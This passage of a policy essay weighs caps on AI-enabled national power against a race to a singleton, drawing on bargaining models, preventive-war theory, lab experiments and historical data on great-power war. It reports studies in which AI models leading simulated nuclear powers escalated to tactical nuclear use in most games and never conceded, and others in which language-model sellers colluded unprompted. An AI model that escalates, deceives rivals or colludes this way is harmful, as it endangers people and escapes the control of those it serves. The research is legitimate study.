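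A smaller prize favors pausing over racing in every case. For equal states, cutting *W* from 1 to 0.7 lowers the two thresholds from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. With *W* = 0.2, a mutual pause is stable at any value of *C*, and mutual racing stops being stable once *C* reaches about 1. More uncertainty also favors pausing. With *W* back at 1, doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the thresholds to 0.8 and 2.2.

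How much a cap reduces *W* depends on the smallest share of power it can leave the loser. Suppose a state's payoff is proportional to its share of power. With two powers under a 60% ceiling, the most unequal split is 60% to 40%, so *W* is at most a third. With three powers, *W* is at most a half under a 40% ceiling and about 0.14 under a 35% ceiling. With five powers under a 30% ceiling, four could hold all the power and leave the fifth with none, so *W* could still be 1. A cap also affects *C*, because *C* is measured relative to the value of winning. If a cap halves the most a winner can get, it doubles *C*.

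### A simplified race

This simplified example omits most of the detail above. Two equal states each choose to race or pause. If they make the same choice, each wins half the time. If only one races, it always wins. If one or both race, there is a single 15% chance of a catastrophe in which each state loses *C* = 1.

A lone racer then expects 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 1 = 0.70, whatever *W* is. A state in a mutual pause expects 1 − *W*/2.

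| *W* | Both pause | Race alone | Pause alone | Both race | Confidence in the rival's pause needed to justify pausing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | −0.15 | 0.28 | no level is enough |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.49 | 81% |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 30% |

With *W* = 1, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma because racing is better for each whatever the other does. Both race, and each gets 0.28 instead of the 0.50 it would get if both paused. With *W* = 0.2, a state that breaks a mutual pause lowers its payoff from 0.90 to 0.70, so the pause is stable. Mutual racing is also stable, since a state that stops alone lowers its payoff from 0.62 to 0.53. The pause is stable whenever *W* is 0.6 or less.

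The last column matters for verification. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which states want to race only if they expect others to. If so, verification doesn't have to be perfect, because the confidence a state needs falls as the advantage of mutual restraint grows. The example is also a trust dilemma if the prize is small enough or the catastrophe bad enough. The paper claims that a non-negligible danger is enough to make both the United States and China prefer that nobody builds superintelligence. That condition seems too weak, because with *W* = 1 and a 15% danger, the example remains a prisoner's dilemma until *C* reaches about 2.3.

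These results assume that the winner will obey the cap. Suppose the cap would hold *W* at 0.2, but each state thinks there is a three-in-eight chance that a victorious rival would break the cap and take everything. The expected *W* is then 0.5, and the confidence the states need in each other rises from 30% to 81%. If they think the cap is as likely to fail as to hold, a mutual pause is barely stable even between states that trust each other completely.

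Under a permanent cap, the choice between racing and pausing may return with every important new technology, and one collapse of trust could start a self-sustaining race. Roussel and colleagues model a single race that ends when one side wins, and they list repeated play and continued development by the loser among the topics for later work. They also expect a pause to be harder to sustain with more than two players, and any ceiling below 50% implies at least three.

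They argue that perceptions are moving towards a pause. The evidence includes a 2023 open letter, with over 30,000 signatures, calling for a six-month halt, as well as opinion polls, the declaration on AI risk that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park, and the safety institutes founded afterwards. This suggests that governments have become more concerned, but it doesn't establish whether they put *C* above the threshold. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, describe an American administration determined to win the AI race and with little interest in whether superintelligence would do what its makers intend. They find little sign that China is racing towards superintelligence, and they warn that American talk of a race could provoke one.

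### Why states fight when a deal would be better

A state that is losing a race can also attack the leader. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, points out that war is destructive, so there is nearly always some settlement that both sides would prefer to it. If everyone agrees that one state would win a war with 80% probability, it could take about 80% of whatever is in dispute, and both sides would avoid the damage of fighting. Fearon finds essentially two reasons why rational leaders might fail to reach such a settlement. They may disagree about who would win, because each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that it has reason to hide or exaggerate. Or they may find a settlement that both would accept today but that one of them would break later, which is called a commitment problem.

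AI could make the disagreements worse. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI capabilities are much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that one side may enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival has already broken into its systems. Both could then go to war expecting to win. The measurements needed for a cap would reduce this risk. But in the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, knowing rivals' capabilities usually increases the danger, so the same inspections that make war less likely might make a race riskier.

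The commitment problem is worse for both critics and defenders of caps, because honest information doesn't solve it. Powell (2006) showed that several apparently different cases, including preventive war (attacking now for fear of being weaker later) and pre-emptive attack, share one mechanism. Power is about to shift, and the side that gains from the shift cannot bind itself to keep honouring today's terms.

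In a simple example, a rising state and a declining state divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods, and they value both periods equally. In each period the rising state proposes a division, and the declining state accepts it or fights. The winner of a war in the first period gets the prize in both periods. War reduces each side's payoff by the same small amount whenever it happens.

Let the rising state's chance of winning a war be *p* now and *q* later. By fighting now, the declining state expects 2 × (1 − *p*), minus the cost of war. If it waits, the best it can hope for in the first period is the whole prize. In the second, the rising state will offer only what the declining state could expect from fighting at that point, which is 1 − *q*, minus the same cost. The costs cancel, so the declining state attacks if

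2 × (1 − *p*) > 1 + (1 − *q*), which simplifies to *q* > 2*p*.

In other words, the declining state attacks if the rising state's chance of winning will more than double. Suppose that chance will rise from 0.3 to 0.9. Fighting now is worth 1.4 to the declining state before costs, and waiting is worth at most 1.1. The rising state could make up the difference by promising it 0.4 in the second period, on top of all of the first. But a state with a 90% chance of winning has no reason to keep that promise, and both sides know it, so they fight even though both would prefer the promised deal.

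Suppose a trusted cap stops the rise at 0.5. Waiting is then worth up to 1.5 to the other state, so there is no war. To keep the peace, the rising state still has to hand over at least 0.9 of the first prize.

If the declining state doubts that the cap will hold, it has to weigh the chance that its rival stops at 0.5 against the chance that the rival rises to 0.9. It keeps the peace only if it is at least 75% sure that the cap will hold. To prevent war, a cap must therefore be credible as well as set at a sensible level. Experimenters have also tested this mechanism with human subjects.

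### When a cap is not enough to prevent war

The factor of two comes from having just two periods. With *N* periods and a single sudden shift after the first, the declining state attacks if *q* is more than *N*/(*N* − 1) times *p*. For ten periods the factor is about 1.11, so even a jump from 0.3 to 0.34 leads to war, and a cap at 0.5 doesn't prevent it. The longer the future that leaders care about, the smaller the sudden shift that can lead them to attack.

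A gradual shift is much less dangerous. If the rising state's chance grows by 0.02 in each of the ten periods, it can compensate the declining state for each small loss as it occurs, and the declining state never has reason to attack. So a cap would need to limit how fast an actor approaches the ceiling as well as where it stops. AI makes this difficult because a breakthrough might take an actor to its ceiling within months.

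The cap can also cause a state to decline. If a leader would win a war today with 80% probability, and a new cap would make it only equal to its rival, the rival's chance of winning would rise from 20% to 50%. That is more than double, so in the two-period example the leader would rather fight than comply. The safest time to adopt a cap is before any state has a large lead, because then no state has to decline.

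The example caps the chance of winning a war, which is different from capping a share of power. An actor with 40% of all AI-enabled power might beat one with 20% almost every time, and two allies with 40% each almost certainly would. A ceiling on power can prevent war only if it keeps enough of the smaller actors able to defend themselves.

These models also can't predict individual wars. Gartzke argues in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that the conditions Fearon identified are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether a particular crisis ends in war depends partly on chance. The calculations above are better read as showing which changes make war more or less likely.

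### The same problem for a would-be singleton

An actor that tries to create a singleton by outgrowing everyone else is a rising state whose future chance of winning approaches 1. In the ten-period example, rivals that wait get at most the first period's prize, so they would attack if they had more than a 10% chance of winning now. The commitment problem is therefore at least as serious for the critic's alternative as for a cap. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to a state approaching superintelligence and finds a significant risk that others would attack first.

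Katzke and Futerman start from the premises of the argument for racing. Anyone who wants the United States to race must think that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. China and Russia would therefore see an American project as a threat to their survival, and might gamble on a limited strike against data centres or chip factories. The project could avoid this danger in three ways. Its rivals might not have noticed the importance of superintelligence, but then there would be no race to win. The project might stay secret, though its size makes this unlikely. Or the rivals might believe they could win, which requires a race so close that nobody has time to spare for safety. The project would also gain no lasting lead if rivals could steal its results, but preventing espionage would give them more reason to attack.

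Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect sabotage before war. They describe an escalation from spying to hidden tampering with training runs, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally wider hostilities. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. A state that bids for dominance should expect rivals to disable its project before it succeeds. The project would be very hard to protect, since surface data centres cannot withstand hypersonic missiles and building one underground could take three to five times as long.

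This would amount to an informal cap that the rivals enforce themselves, without a treaty. But the scheme relies on big, visible targets, and Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Sabotage might therefore delay a bid for dominance for some years but be of little use as a permanent safeguard.

It is also uncertain whether the attacks would happen. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons for doubt. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, and leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. (This reason weakens as the subject becomes more familiar; the heads of OpenAI now call publicly for limits on superintelligence.) Cyberattacks might not stop a determined programme. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over computers that appear harmless.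 Even when only the United States had nuclear weapons, it didn't attack the Soviet programme, although the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive strikes.

Rendall and colleagues still think a state might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. They consider this especially likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Taiwan adds to the danger because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and is already a possible cause of war between the United States and China.

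Fear of a singleton also depends on whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. To do so, it might have to find every submarine and mobile launcher, or build a missile defence that lets nothing through. In a chapter for the RAND Corporation that Rendall and colleagues discuss, Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. If he is right, the would-be singleton can't safely disarm its rivals, and they have less reason to attack it early. But it also isn't a singleton, because other powers can still threaten it. Even then, a state that wrongly expects a disarming strike may start a war by firing first in a crisis.

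### Whether a leading power could promise restraint

A rising power could try to reassure its rivals. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States might convince other states that it would not destroy their independence even if AI made it able to. In their signalling model, the leading state is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. It sends a costly signal, and its rival then decides whether to attack. If the rival does not attack, the leader gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it.

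In this model, a state cannot reassure others by spending money up front, because an aggressive state gains even more than a restrained one from avoiding a preventive war and so would spend at least as much. A penalty that falls only on a leader who breaks its promise can work, but it must be at least as large as everything an aggressive leader could gain from domination. For example, another country could hold a large number of the leader's AI chips, let the leader use them remotely, and destroy them if it attacked anyone. Patell and Guest admit that a leader with superintelligence might seize the chips back, or be so rich that losing them hardly mattered.

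A promise can also fail because the people in charge change. Let *r* be the chance that a restrained leader has turned aggressive by the time it holds the advantage, *k* the cost to the rival of a preventive war, and *V* its loss from being dominated. The rival holds off only if

*r* ≤ *k*/*V*.

If domination would be 20 times as bad for a state as war, the state will tolerate at most a 5% chance of betrayal. Elections and successions alone could raise the risk above that.

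Ordinary uncertainty makes reassurance easier. The rival may doubt that AI can bring a decisive advantage, that the United States will gain it first, or that the United States would abuse it. If the rival puts the chances of these at 50%, 50% and 30%, each assuming the previous ones happen, the chance of all three is 7.5%. A rival that regards domination as ten times as bad as war would then wait rather than attack. Partial reassurance is enough when the rival is close to its threshold for attacking, so Patell and Guest suggest combining several weak measures, such as writing respect for other states' sovereignty into the rules that govern AI systems and giving Congress more control over first strikes.

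They also consider ways to make domination impossible, including weapons that can fire only after an attack. Each side would want a trigger that it secretly knew how to fool. The leader would also have to guarantee that its AI would never help build an unrestricted successor. A guarantee strong enough to reassure everyone would bring the leader close to accepting a cap, because it would have given up the means to overpower others.

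Verification is a problem for both sides of the debate, and probably a bigger one for caps. Katzke and Futerman draw on research by Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often reveal too many military secrets. The problem is worst when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and when it is used throughout the economy. Katzke and Futerman therefore think that a treaty against building superintelligence could work, because such a project would stand out, but that arms control for AI in general probably couldn't. A cap on shares of AI-enabled power is mostly like general AI arms control, since inspectors would have to assess AI throughout every member's economy and armed forces.

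Creating a singleton by outgrowing everyone would risk preventive war only once, whereas a capped world faces smaller dangers for as long as it lasts. If the attempt carried a 10% chance of a catastrophic war, it would be as risky as about 105 years in a capped world with a constant risk of 0.1% a year. But if the capped world's yearly risk halved every 50 years from 0.1%, its total risk would approach only about 7%, which is lower than the risk of the attempt.

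## Laboratory experiments and simulated crises

In the formal models, actors work out their best move and make it. Experimenters can test whether real people do this by putting them in a simplified version of the same situation and paying them according to how well they do. They can also change one condition at a time, which nobody can do with real wars. In the last few years, researchers have run similar games with AI systems playing national leaders or the users of a shared resource.

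### Bargaining when power is about to shift

A rising power cannot guarantee that it will honour today's terms once it is stronger, so its rival has a reason to fight early. Tingley (2011), in *The Dark Side of the Future*, tested whether people do so. In each period, player A offered player B part of a prize worth one point, and B accepted or refused. A refusal represented war. Each player lost 0.2 points, and a computer then drew a winner, who received the whole prize in that period and any later periods. Both players knew that A's chance of winning the draw was 30% in the first period and 70% from the second period on.

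After each period, the computer decided at random whether the pair would continue. For 36 participants the chance of another period was 30%, and for another 36 it was 70%. Call this chance δ, the cost of war *c*, and player A's chance of winning *p* now and *q* later. In theory, B should refuse any first offer, even the whole prize, if

δ*q* − *p* > *c*(1 − δ)²

When δ is 0.7, the left side is 0.19 and the right side is 0.018, so B should fight. When δ is 0.3, the left side is negative, and B should accept an offer of about 0.73.

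Each participant played against the eleven others in the session, then against all of them again. The table shows the share of first-period offers that participants refused.

| First-period offers | 30% chance of another period | 70% chance of another period |
|---|---|---|
| All offers, first run | 55% | 54% |
| All offers, second run | 51% | 63% |
| Offers of 0.7 or more, first run | 24% | 43% |
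| Offers of 0.7 or more, second run | 35% | 61% |

A longer future made people more likely to refuse a generous offer, as the theory predicts. Across all offers, the effect appeared only once people had experience with the game, and the evidence for it was fairly weak (*p* = 0.08 on a one-sided test). The theory also predicts peace in one condition and certain war in the other, but the results were far from this. About half the first offers failed even when a peaceful deal was available, partly because player A offered too little. In the second run of that condition, offers averaged 0.63, well below 0.73.

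A permanent cap would lengthen the future in which rivals must deal with one another, but it would also limit how strong player A could become. With δ at 0.7, a trusted limit of 45% on A's later chance of winning would remove B's reason to fight. With δ at 0.9, the limit would have to be about 34%, barely above A's starting chance. Tingley didn't test such limits, but he cites theoretical work by Chadefaux showing that players can escape the commitment problem if they can bargain over the distribution of power, as they would in agreeing to a cap.

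The participants were students who earned an average of $17 or $24 for about an hour, depending on the condition. A national leader might be more careful with a country than the students were with a few dollars, or might learn less, because a leader can't fight 22 wars for practice.

### Cooperation with and without an enforcer

A longer future usually has the opposite effect when people share a resource or face a prisoner's dilemma, because someone who cheats now may lose the others' cooperation later. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent much of her career studying shared resources such as fisheries and forests, which are hard to fence off and which any user can deplete for the rest.

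*Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1998) describes the basic laboratory version of the commons problem. Each member of a small group divides tokens between an investment with a fixed return and a shared resource, which pays less per token as the group puts in more. Participants achieved 37% of the maximum available gain when they had 10 tokens each, but −3% when they had 25, slightly worse than if they had put nothing into the shared resource.

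Power was equal within both kinds of group, because every member had the same number of tokens, but the groups with greater capacity did more damage. This is a difficulty for defenders of caps, because a limit on each actor's share of power still allows all actors to grow more destructive at the same pace.

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) then changed the rules in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, whose title comes from Hobbes's line that covenants without the sword are only words. In one version, participants could discuss what to do, either once or repeatedly, but nobody enforced their promises. In another, they couldn't talk but could pay to fine one another. In the last, they talked once and could fine one another afterwards.

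Talking helped a great deal even though the promises were not binding. Ostrom (2009) returned to this result in her Nobel lecture. Fines without talk reduced overuse, but participants spent so much fining one another that they used up the gain. The best results came from groups that talked and then agreed on their own system of fines.

Later experiments mostly confirm that talking helps, but their results on fines are mixed. In some, fines added nothing once people could talk. In others, where some members gained more from cooperation than the rest, groups did best with both talk and fines. Even these groups fell well short of the maximum, because many settled on equal arrangements that wasted part of the gain. Groups that began by fining one another were also less likely to reach an agreement afterwards. Three powers holding 40%, 40% and 20% in a capped world might have similar trouble,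 and would do better to negotiate before any of them imposes penalties.

People will also choose to live under sanctions. In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (2006), Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach let participants choose each round between a group whose members could punish and reward one another and a group without sanctions. Most began in the group without sanctions, but free riders ruined it, and nearly everyone eventually moved to the other group, where contributions were high. Unlike powers that share a planet, though, the participants could leave a failing group.

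None of these groups had a ruler, but the experimenters kept honest accounts, collected every fine and made theft impossible. A participant who owed a fine couldn't refuse to pay it or attack the person who had imposed it. The experiments are good evidence that people can make their own rules and decide whom to punish without a central authority, but much weaker evidence that they can carry out the punishments without one. Enforcing caps would mean punishing actors that have their own armies.

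### AI models in simulated nuclear crises

Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (February 2026) reported 21 games in which AI models led two rival nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each turn, each side predicted the other's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to nuclear attacks on cities.

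At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases the simulation's random accidents turned an already extreme move by GPT-5.2 into a full attack. Nuclear moves seldom deterred opponents, who de-escalated after only 25% of them. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

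GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when the scenario had a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games and lost all four against other models. With one, it used them in every game and won six out of eight. Payne concedes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, some of them about national survival, so it is hard to tell how much of the change time pressure caused.

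Restraint also depended on the opponent. In one scenario, two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other for 40 turns, and neither went further than announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. In the same scenario, GPT-5.2 lost to Claude after 19 turns of moderate escalation. Payne and Alloui-Cros had found a similar pattern in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, where OpenAI's models cooperated readily and did disastrously among hostile players. A capped world usually has at least three actors, so one aggressive actor might be enough to end everyone's restraint. Payne's games had only two sides, however, and he leaves crises with more than two for later work.

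The rules and instructions reward escalation, so the 95% figure should not be read as a forecast. One side's gain is always the other's loss, so the two sides cannot both gain from a settlement. The side that escalates more gains territory, and threats against cities count for less until one side has used a tactical weapon. A side that launches an all-out nuclear attack can still win. In the first-strike scenario, the briefing states that hesitation means annihilation and that "success requires decisive nuclear action".

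The instructions also weaken Payne's evidence on preventive war. He found that in every game between a rising and a declining power, models reasoned that they should act before the balance shifted. But Claude's notes quote the scenario as stating that "this opportunity may not come again", so the model may have been repeating its briefing rather than discovering the commitment problem for itself.

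Framing can change the results a good deal. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models on an imagined dispute over Greenland. The models chose escalatory actions 10.7% of the time in the basic version and 28.6% of the time when the prompt framed the dispute around coercion. All eight escalated more often under the coercion framing.

Payne's games had no human players, so they can't show whether the models were more warlike than people would have been under the same rules. Payne cites a study by Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Newer models have since replaced those used in both studies, and Payne leaves open whether his findings will hold for later generations.

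### AI agents sharing a resource

Simulations of shared resources leave more room for cooperation. In GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, AI agents harvest a shared renewable resource such as a fishery. *Theory of Scene* (September 2026) sets out the rules of a recent version. The pool holds up to 100 units. Each agent privately decides how much to take, and whatever is left doubles, up to that limit. The pool collapses if it falls below 5 units, and a game lasts at most 12 rounds.

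A group can take 50 units a round without shrinking the pool. Each unit it takes beyond that leaves it two fewer in the next round. Suppose five agents each take 10 units a round. One of them could grab 60 in the first round and end the game, but by cooperating it can get 130 over 12 rounds (10 in each of the first eleven, and 20 when the group divides the whole pool at the end). By the ninth round, further cooperation would bring it only 50, so it would get more by grabbing 60. Agents who foresee this may grab even earlier. A permanent cap has no final round, so it is less vulnerable to this kind of unravelling than an arrangement with a fixed end date.

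Most groups in the original GovSim failed to preserve their resource. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of these failures to the models' inability to think through the long-term effects of what they took. The models, which included GPT-4o, dated from 2024 or earlier. They could negotiate between rounds, which had helped people greatly in Ostrom's experiments, but negotiation is of little use to agents that can't work out what to agree on. Better reasoning may since have fixed part of this problem, but *Draining the Energy Commons* (July 2026) still treats AI agents' self-defeating overuse of a shared energy supply as a coordination failure.

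*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) argues that groups of AI agents can deliberate better about a shared resource if they elect leaders from among themselves, without human involvement. Such leaders would be a kind of central authority, but one that the members create and could replace.

More cooperation among a few actors can leave everyone else worse off. *Draining the Energy Commons* cites experiments in which language models acting as competing sellers learned to collude or divide up the market without being told to. Two actors who each held 40% of the world's power could similarly collude to dominate everyone else.

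### When one agent could take everything

Participants in Tingley's and Ostrom's laboratory experiments could not use a victory to rule the others permanently. The early AI simulations didn't allow this either. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* notes that they gave all agents the same options or imposed institutions from outside. Its own simulation, SovSim, gives one agent the right to take everything left in the pool. That is closer to the danger a cap is meant to prevent, though the rules give the agent this power, so it doesn't have to seize it.

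The possibility of seizing power changes how a long future affects cooperation. Suppose *n* equal actors each expect to keep a share of 1/*n* indefinitely. One of them could try to take everything, but would lose everything if it failed. Ignoring losses from the fighting, the attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is greater than 1/*n*, or one in three for three actors. A longer future doesn't change this threshold, because it raises the value of cooperating and the value of ruling by the same proportion. An actor that would never overfish a shared lake might still try to conquer its neighbours, unless the cap kept its chance of success low or the others could inflict heavy losses on it.

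Several independent agents can therefore keep cooperating without a ruler if they can talk, understand the long-term consequences of their choices and punish cheating, and if they expect to keep dealing with one another. The experiments support this only where no agent can become strong enough to ignore the penalties.

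## What history shows about the number of great powers and war

Great powers have usually been strong enough to ignore penalties, and they have fought often enough for political scientists to look for patterns. Since the 1960s, scholars have argued over whether the world is safest with many great powers, two, or one.

### Many powers or two

Deutsch and Singer argued in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (1964) that wars should become rarer and less intense as a system moves from two great powers towards many. They defined stability as the probability that no state becomes dominant, most states survive and no large-scale war breaks out. A working cap would guarantee the first condition, but states might still be destroyed or fight a large-scale war.

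Part of their argument concerns the number of relationships between powers. With *n* powers there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so two powers form one pair, three form three and five form ten. With only two powers, every dispute is between the same two sides. With five, an opponent on one issue is often a partner on another, and powers outside a dispute can mediate.

The rest of Deutsch and Singer's argument supposes that a state must give a rival some minimum share of its attention before moving towards armed conflict with it. A power with a single rival can give it all its attention, but if there are five powers and one divides its attention equally among its four rivals, each gets 25%. If the minimum were 30%, conflicts could develop among two, three or four powers but not among five.

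The argument depends heavily on that minimum. Suppose instead that each pair's risk of war is proportional to the attention the two powers give each other. Five powers then have two and a half times the total risk of two, because the number of pairs grows faster than attention shrinks. If each pair's risk is proportional to the square of that attention, five powers have only 63% of the risk of two. So the argument works only if each pair's risk falls much faster than attention. Powers also rarely divide their attention equally. In a world split 40%, 40% and 20%, the two largest would probably watch each other most closely.

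Kenneth Waltz argued the opposite in *The Stability of a Bipolar World* (1964), that a world with two great powers is more stable than one with several. His example was the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union could each survive a nuclear attack and retaliate, so neither dared to attack. Each could also restrain its own allies, as the United States did when Britain and France tried to take the Suez Canal in 1956. Waltz agreed that having many rivals divides a state's attention, but he thought this made miscalculation more likely. Waltz (2000) still held that competition is more complicated among several powers than between two, because each is uncertain about the strength of more rivals.

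Deutsch and Singer preferred a system of many powers, but in their model even that system eventually destroys itself, although a rigid division into two camps is less stable. They hoped that a move towards more powers would give the world time to find a more dependable basis for order. One of their examples is Italy, where the number of city states fell from 70 or 80 in 1300 to 10 by 1527. A permanent cap would forbid most of the conquests and mergers that reduce the number of powers in this way. Their model doesn't cover a system in which powers can neither absorb one another nor leave, and it sets aside radical changes in weapons, which are the main worry about superintelligence.

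### What the statistics show

Singer worked with Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey on a statistical test, *Capability Distribution, Uncertainty, and Major Power War, 1820–1965* (1972). They estimated each major power's share of the group's population, industry and military strength, and then combined the shares into an index of concentration:

concentration = standard deviation of the shares / largest standard deviation possible for that number of powers

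The index is 0 if all powers are equal and 1 if one power has everything. Under a 40% ceiling, three powers can score at most 0.2, with shares of 40%, 40% and 20%.

Singer, Bremer and Stuckey compared the index with the amount of war, measured in nation-months (a war in which three states fight for ten months counts as 30). More concentrated power went with more war in the nineteenth century but less war in the twentieth. Since a cap keeps concentration low, someone relying only on the nineteenth-century data would expect a capped world to be fairly peaceful, and would expect the reverse from the twentieth-century data alone.

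Wayman, in *Bipolarity and War*, argued that much of the dispute came from using "bipolar" for two different things. It can mean that two hostile states are far stronger than any other, or that nearly all states belong to one of two hostile alliance blocs. Europe in the Second World War had two blocs, but they contained several powers that depended on one another. By the early 1970s, it had two superpowers but looser blocs. From 1815 to 1965, the correlation between Wayman's measures of the two kinds of bipolarity was only 0.01. Waltz could therefore be right about power while Deutsch and Singer were right about alliances.

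Wayman treated power as bipolar when the two strongest states held more than half of the major powers' combined capabilities. Power was more evenly spread 34% of the time, and 27% of the major powers' wars began in those years, so wars were not more frequent when power was more even. They did tend to be larger. About three-quarters of the wars that began in those years were large, including both world wars, while about three-quarters of those that began in bipolar years were small.

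Wayman's explanation is that powers that need their allies can't risk restraining them. In 1914 Germany had one important ally in Europe, Austria-Hungary, and promised to support it against Serbia whatever happened. A stronger Germany could have let its ally back down.

The results for alliances again differed between the centuries. Blocs tended to tighten before wars in the twentieth century but loosen before them in the nineteenth, perhaps because frightened states wanted to avoid firm commitments. Wayman called the analysis preliminary. He had only about 30 observations, one every five years, and states also change their alliances when they expect a war, so it is hard to tell cause from effect.

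A cap of 25% or less would limit the two largest powers to half of the total, so power would always fall in Wayman's evenly spread category, in which wars were bigger. Caps of 30% or 40% would allow either category. This is weak evidence for preferring a higher cap, and it depends heavily on the two world wars. A cap on shares also would not stop powers from forming two hostile blocs.

Data for 1816 to 2007 suggest that cooperation matters as well. There was less conflict between states when power was concentrated and the great powers also managed their affairs together, through shared institutions and alliances that weren't aimed at any of them. This coordination was strongest in 1816–1822, just after the Congress of Vienna, and weakest in the Cold War between 1950 and 1970. Great powers in a capped world could coordinate in this way, but power could not be very concentrated.

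### One dominant power

The collapse of the Soviet Union left the United States as the only great power. Wohlforth (1999) argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* that American dominance would be lasting and peaceful. Earlier great powers had fought over who would lead the international system, but no state could now hope to win such a contest against the United States. It also had the means and the motive to calm disputes among other important states, most of which would do better siding with it than opposing it. The main danger Wohlforth saw was that the United States might disengage.

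In *Unrest Assured*, Monteiro accepted that great powers cannot fight each other when there is only one, but argued that other wars become more likely. A small state that quarrels with the only great power cannot turn to another for protection, as it could if there were several. It may arm itself or test how much the dominant power will tolerate, and either can lead to war. If the dominant power withdraws, other states may fight among themselves.

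By Monteiro's count, the United States was at war for 13 of the first 22 years after the Cold War, fighting over Kuwait, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. Those two decades make up less than 10% of American history but more than 25% of the country's time at war. The table shows his figures, along with the average time between wars that involved a great power.

| Period | Great powers | Share of time each spent at war | Wars involving a great power | One such war every |
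|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1816–1945 | several | 18% | 33 | 4 years |
| 1946–1989 | two | 16% | 3 | 15 years |
| 1990–2011 | one | 59% | 4 | 5.5 years |

Monteiro concludes that the period with one great power was the most prone to conflict. But his figures are averages per great power, and before 1945 there were about six great powers at a time, so each could be at peace in most years while wars were still frequent. The share of years in which at least one great power was at war was highest when there were several great powers and lowest when there were two. This share is a better guide to the risk of catastrophe, because everyone bears that risk, whoever starts the war.

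The table also counts Kosovo and the Second World War as one war each. Wohlforth (2012), in *Article Review 17*, objected that by almost any other measure, including the number of people killed and the chance of dying in organised violence, the years since 1990 had been the most peaceful since the modern state system formed. He called Monteiro's figures a convoluted way of saying "Iraq and Afghanistan", two long struggles against insurgents that accounted for well over 90% of the casualties and costs of American wars since 1990. But he accepted that his own earlier account was incomplete, because peace among the major powers also depends on the dominant power choosing to provide security. Both men wrote before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

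In an earlier article, *Unipolarity, Status Competition, and Great Power War*, Wohlforth gave another reason to fear a return to several great powers. People care about their rank for its own sake, and rivals have less room to dispute rank when one power is clearly ahead. A cap would keep the leading powers close together, so disputes over rank could be common even among powers that had little to fear from one another. An agreed ranking might help, but a cap wouldn't provide one.

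None of this evidence comes from a world with a singleton. Monteiro lists eight other states with nuclear weapons, all able to deter the United States, and he excludes from his theory any state strong enough to control every other state's behavior abroad. Wohlforth's main argument would apply even more strongly to a singleton, since it would also face no rival great powers. But the American wars after 1990 suggest that a state seeking complete supremacy might have to fight many wars like the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the American government justified largely by the need to disarm a defiant state.

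A single government doesn't guarantee internal peace either. The Taiping rebellion in China, from 1850 to 1864, killed perhaps 20 million people, far more than any war between states in the nineteenth century. Monteiro's figures leave it out because they cover only wars between states. No past government has had the security against revolt that a singleton would need.

Scholars also disagree about how many great powers exist now. Brooks (2023), in *The Myth of Multipolarity*, argues that the United States is still the only one. The Stimson Center's *Assumption Testing* describes the emerging system as "unbalanced multipolarity", driven partly by China's rise and the growth of middle powers. Motin notes that many scholars count three (the United States, China and Russia), but finds no earlier modern system with exactly three. The debate about caps therefore has the least evidence about a kind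 of system that a 40% ceiling could produce.

### The American nuclear monopoly

Between 1945 and 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, which gave it an unusual opportunity to create a world authority. Many scientists and politicians expected the monopoly to be short and a nuclear arms race to follow. In January 1946, the United Nations set up a commission to find a way to control atomic energy.

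An American committee led by Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, a public administrator, produced the first detailed plan that March. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer supplied many of the ideas. The committee doubted that inspectors could police national programmes, because the same plants could make fuel for reactors or material for bombs. It proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant itself. Uranium mining by anyone else would then be a clear violation.

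The authority would spread its plants among several countries. If a state seized the plants on its territory, the others would have plants too, and time to respond before that state could build a large stock of bombs. This part of the plan resembled a power cap because it aimed to stop any country from gaining a decisive lead in one technology.

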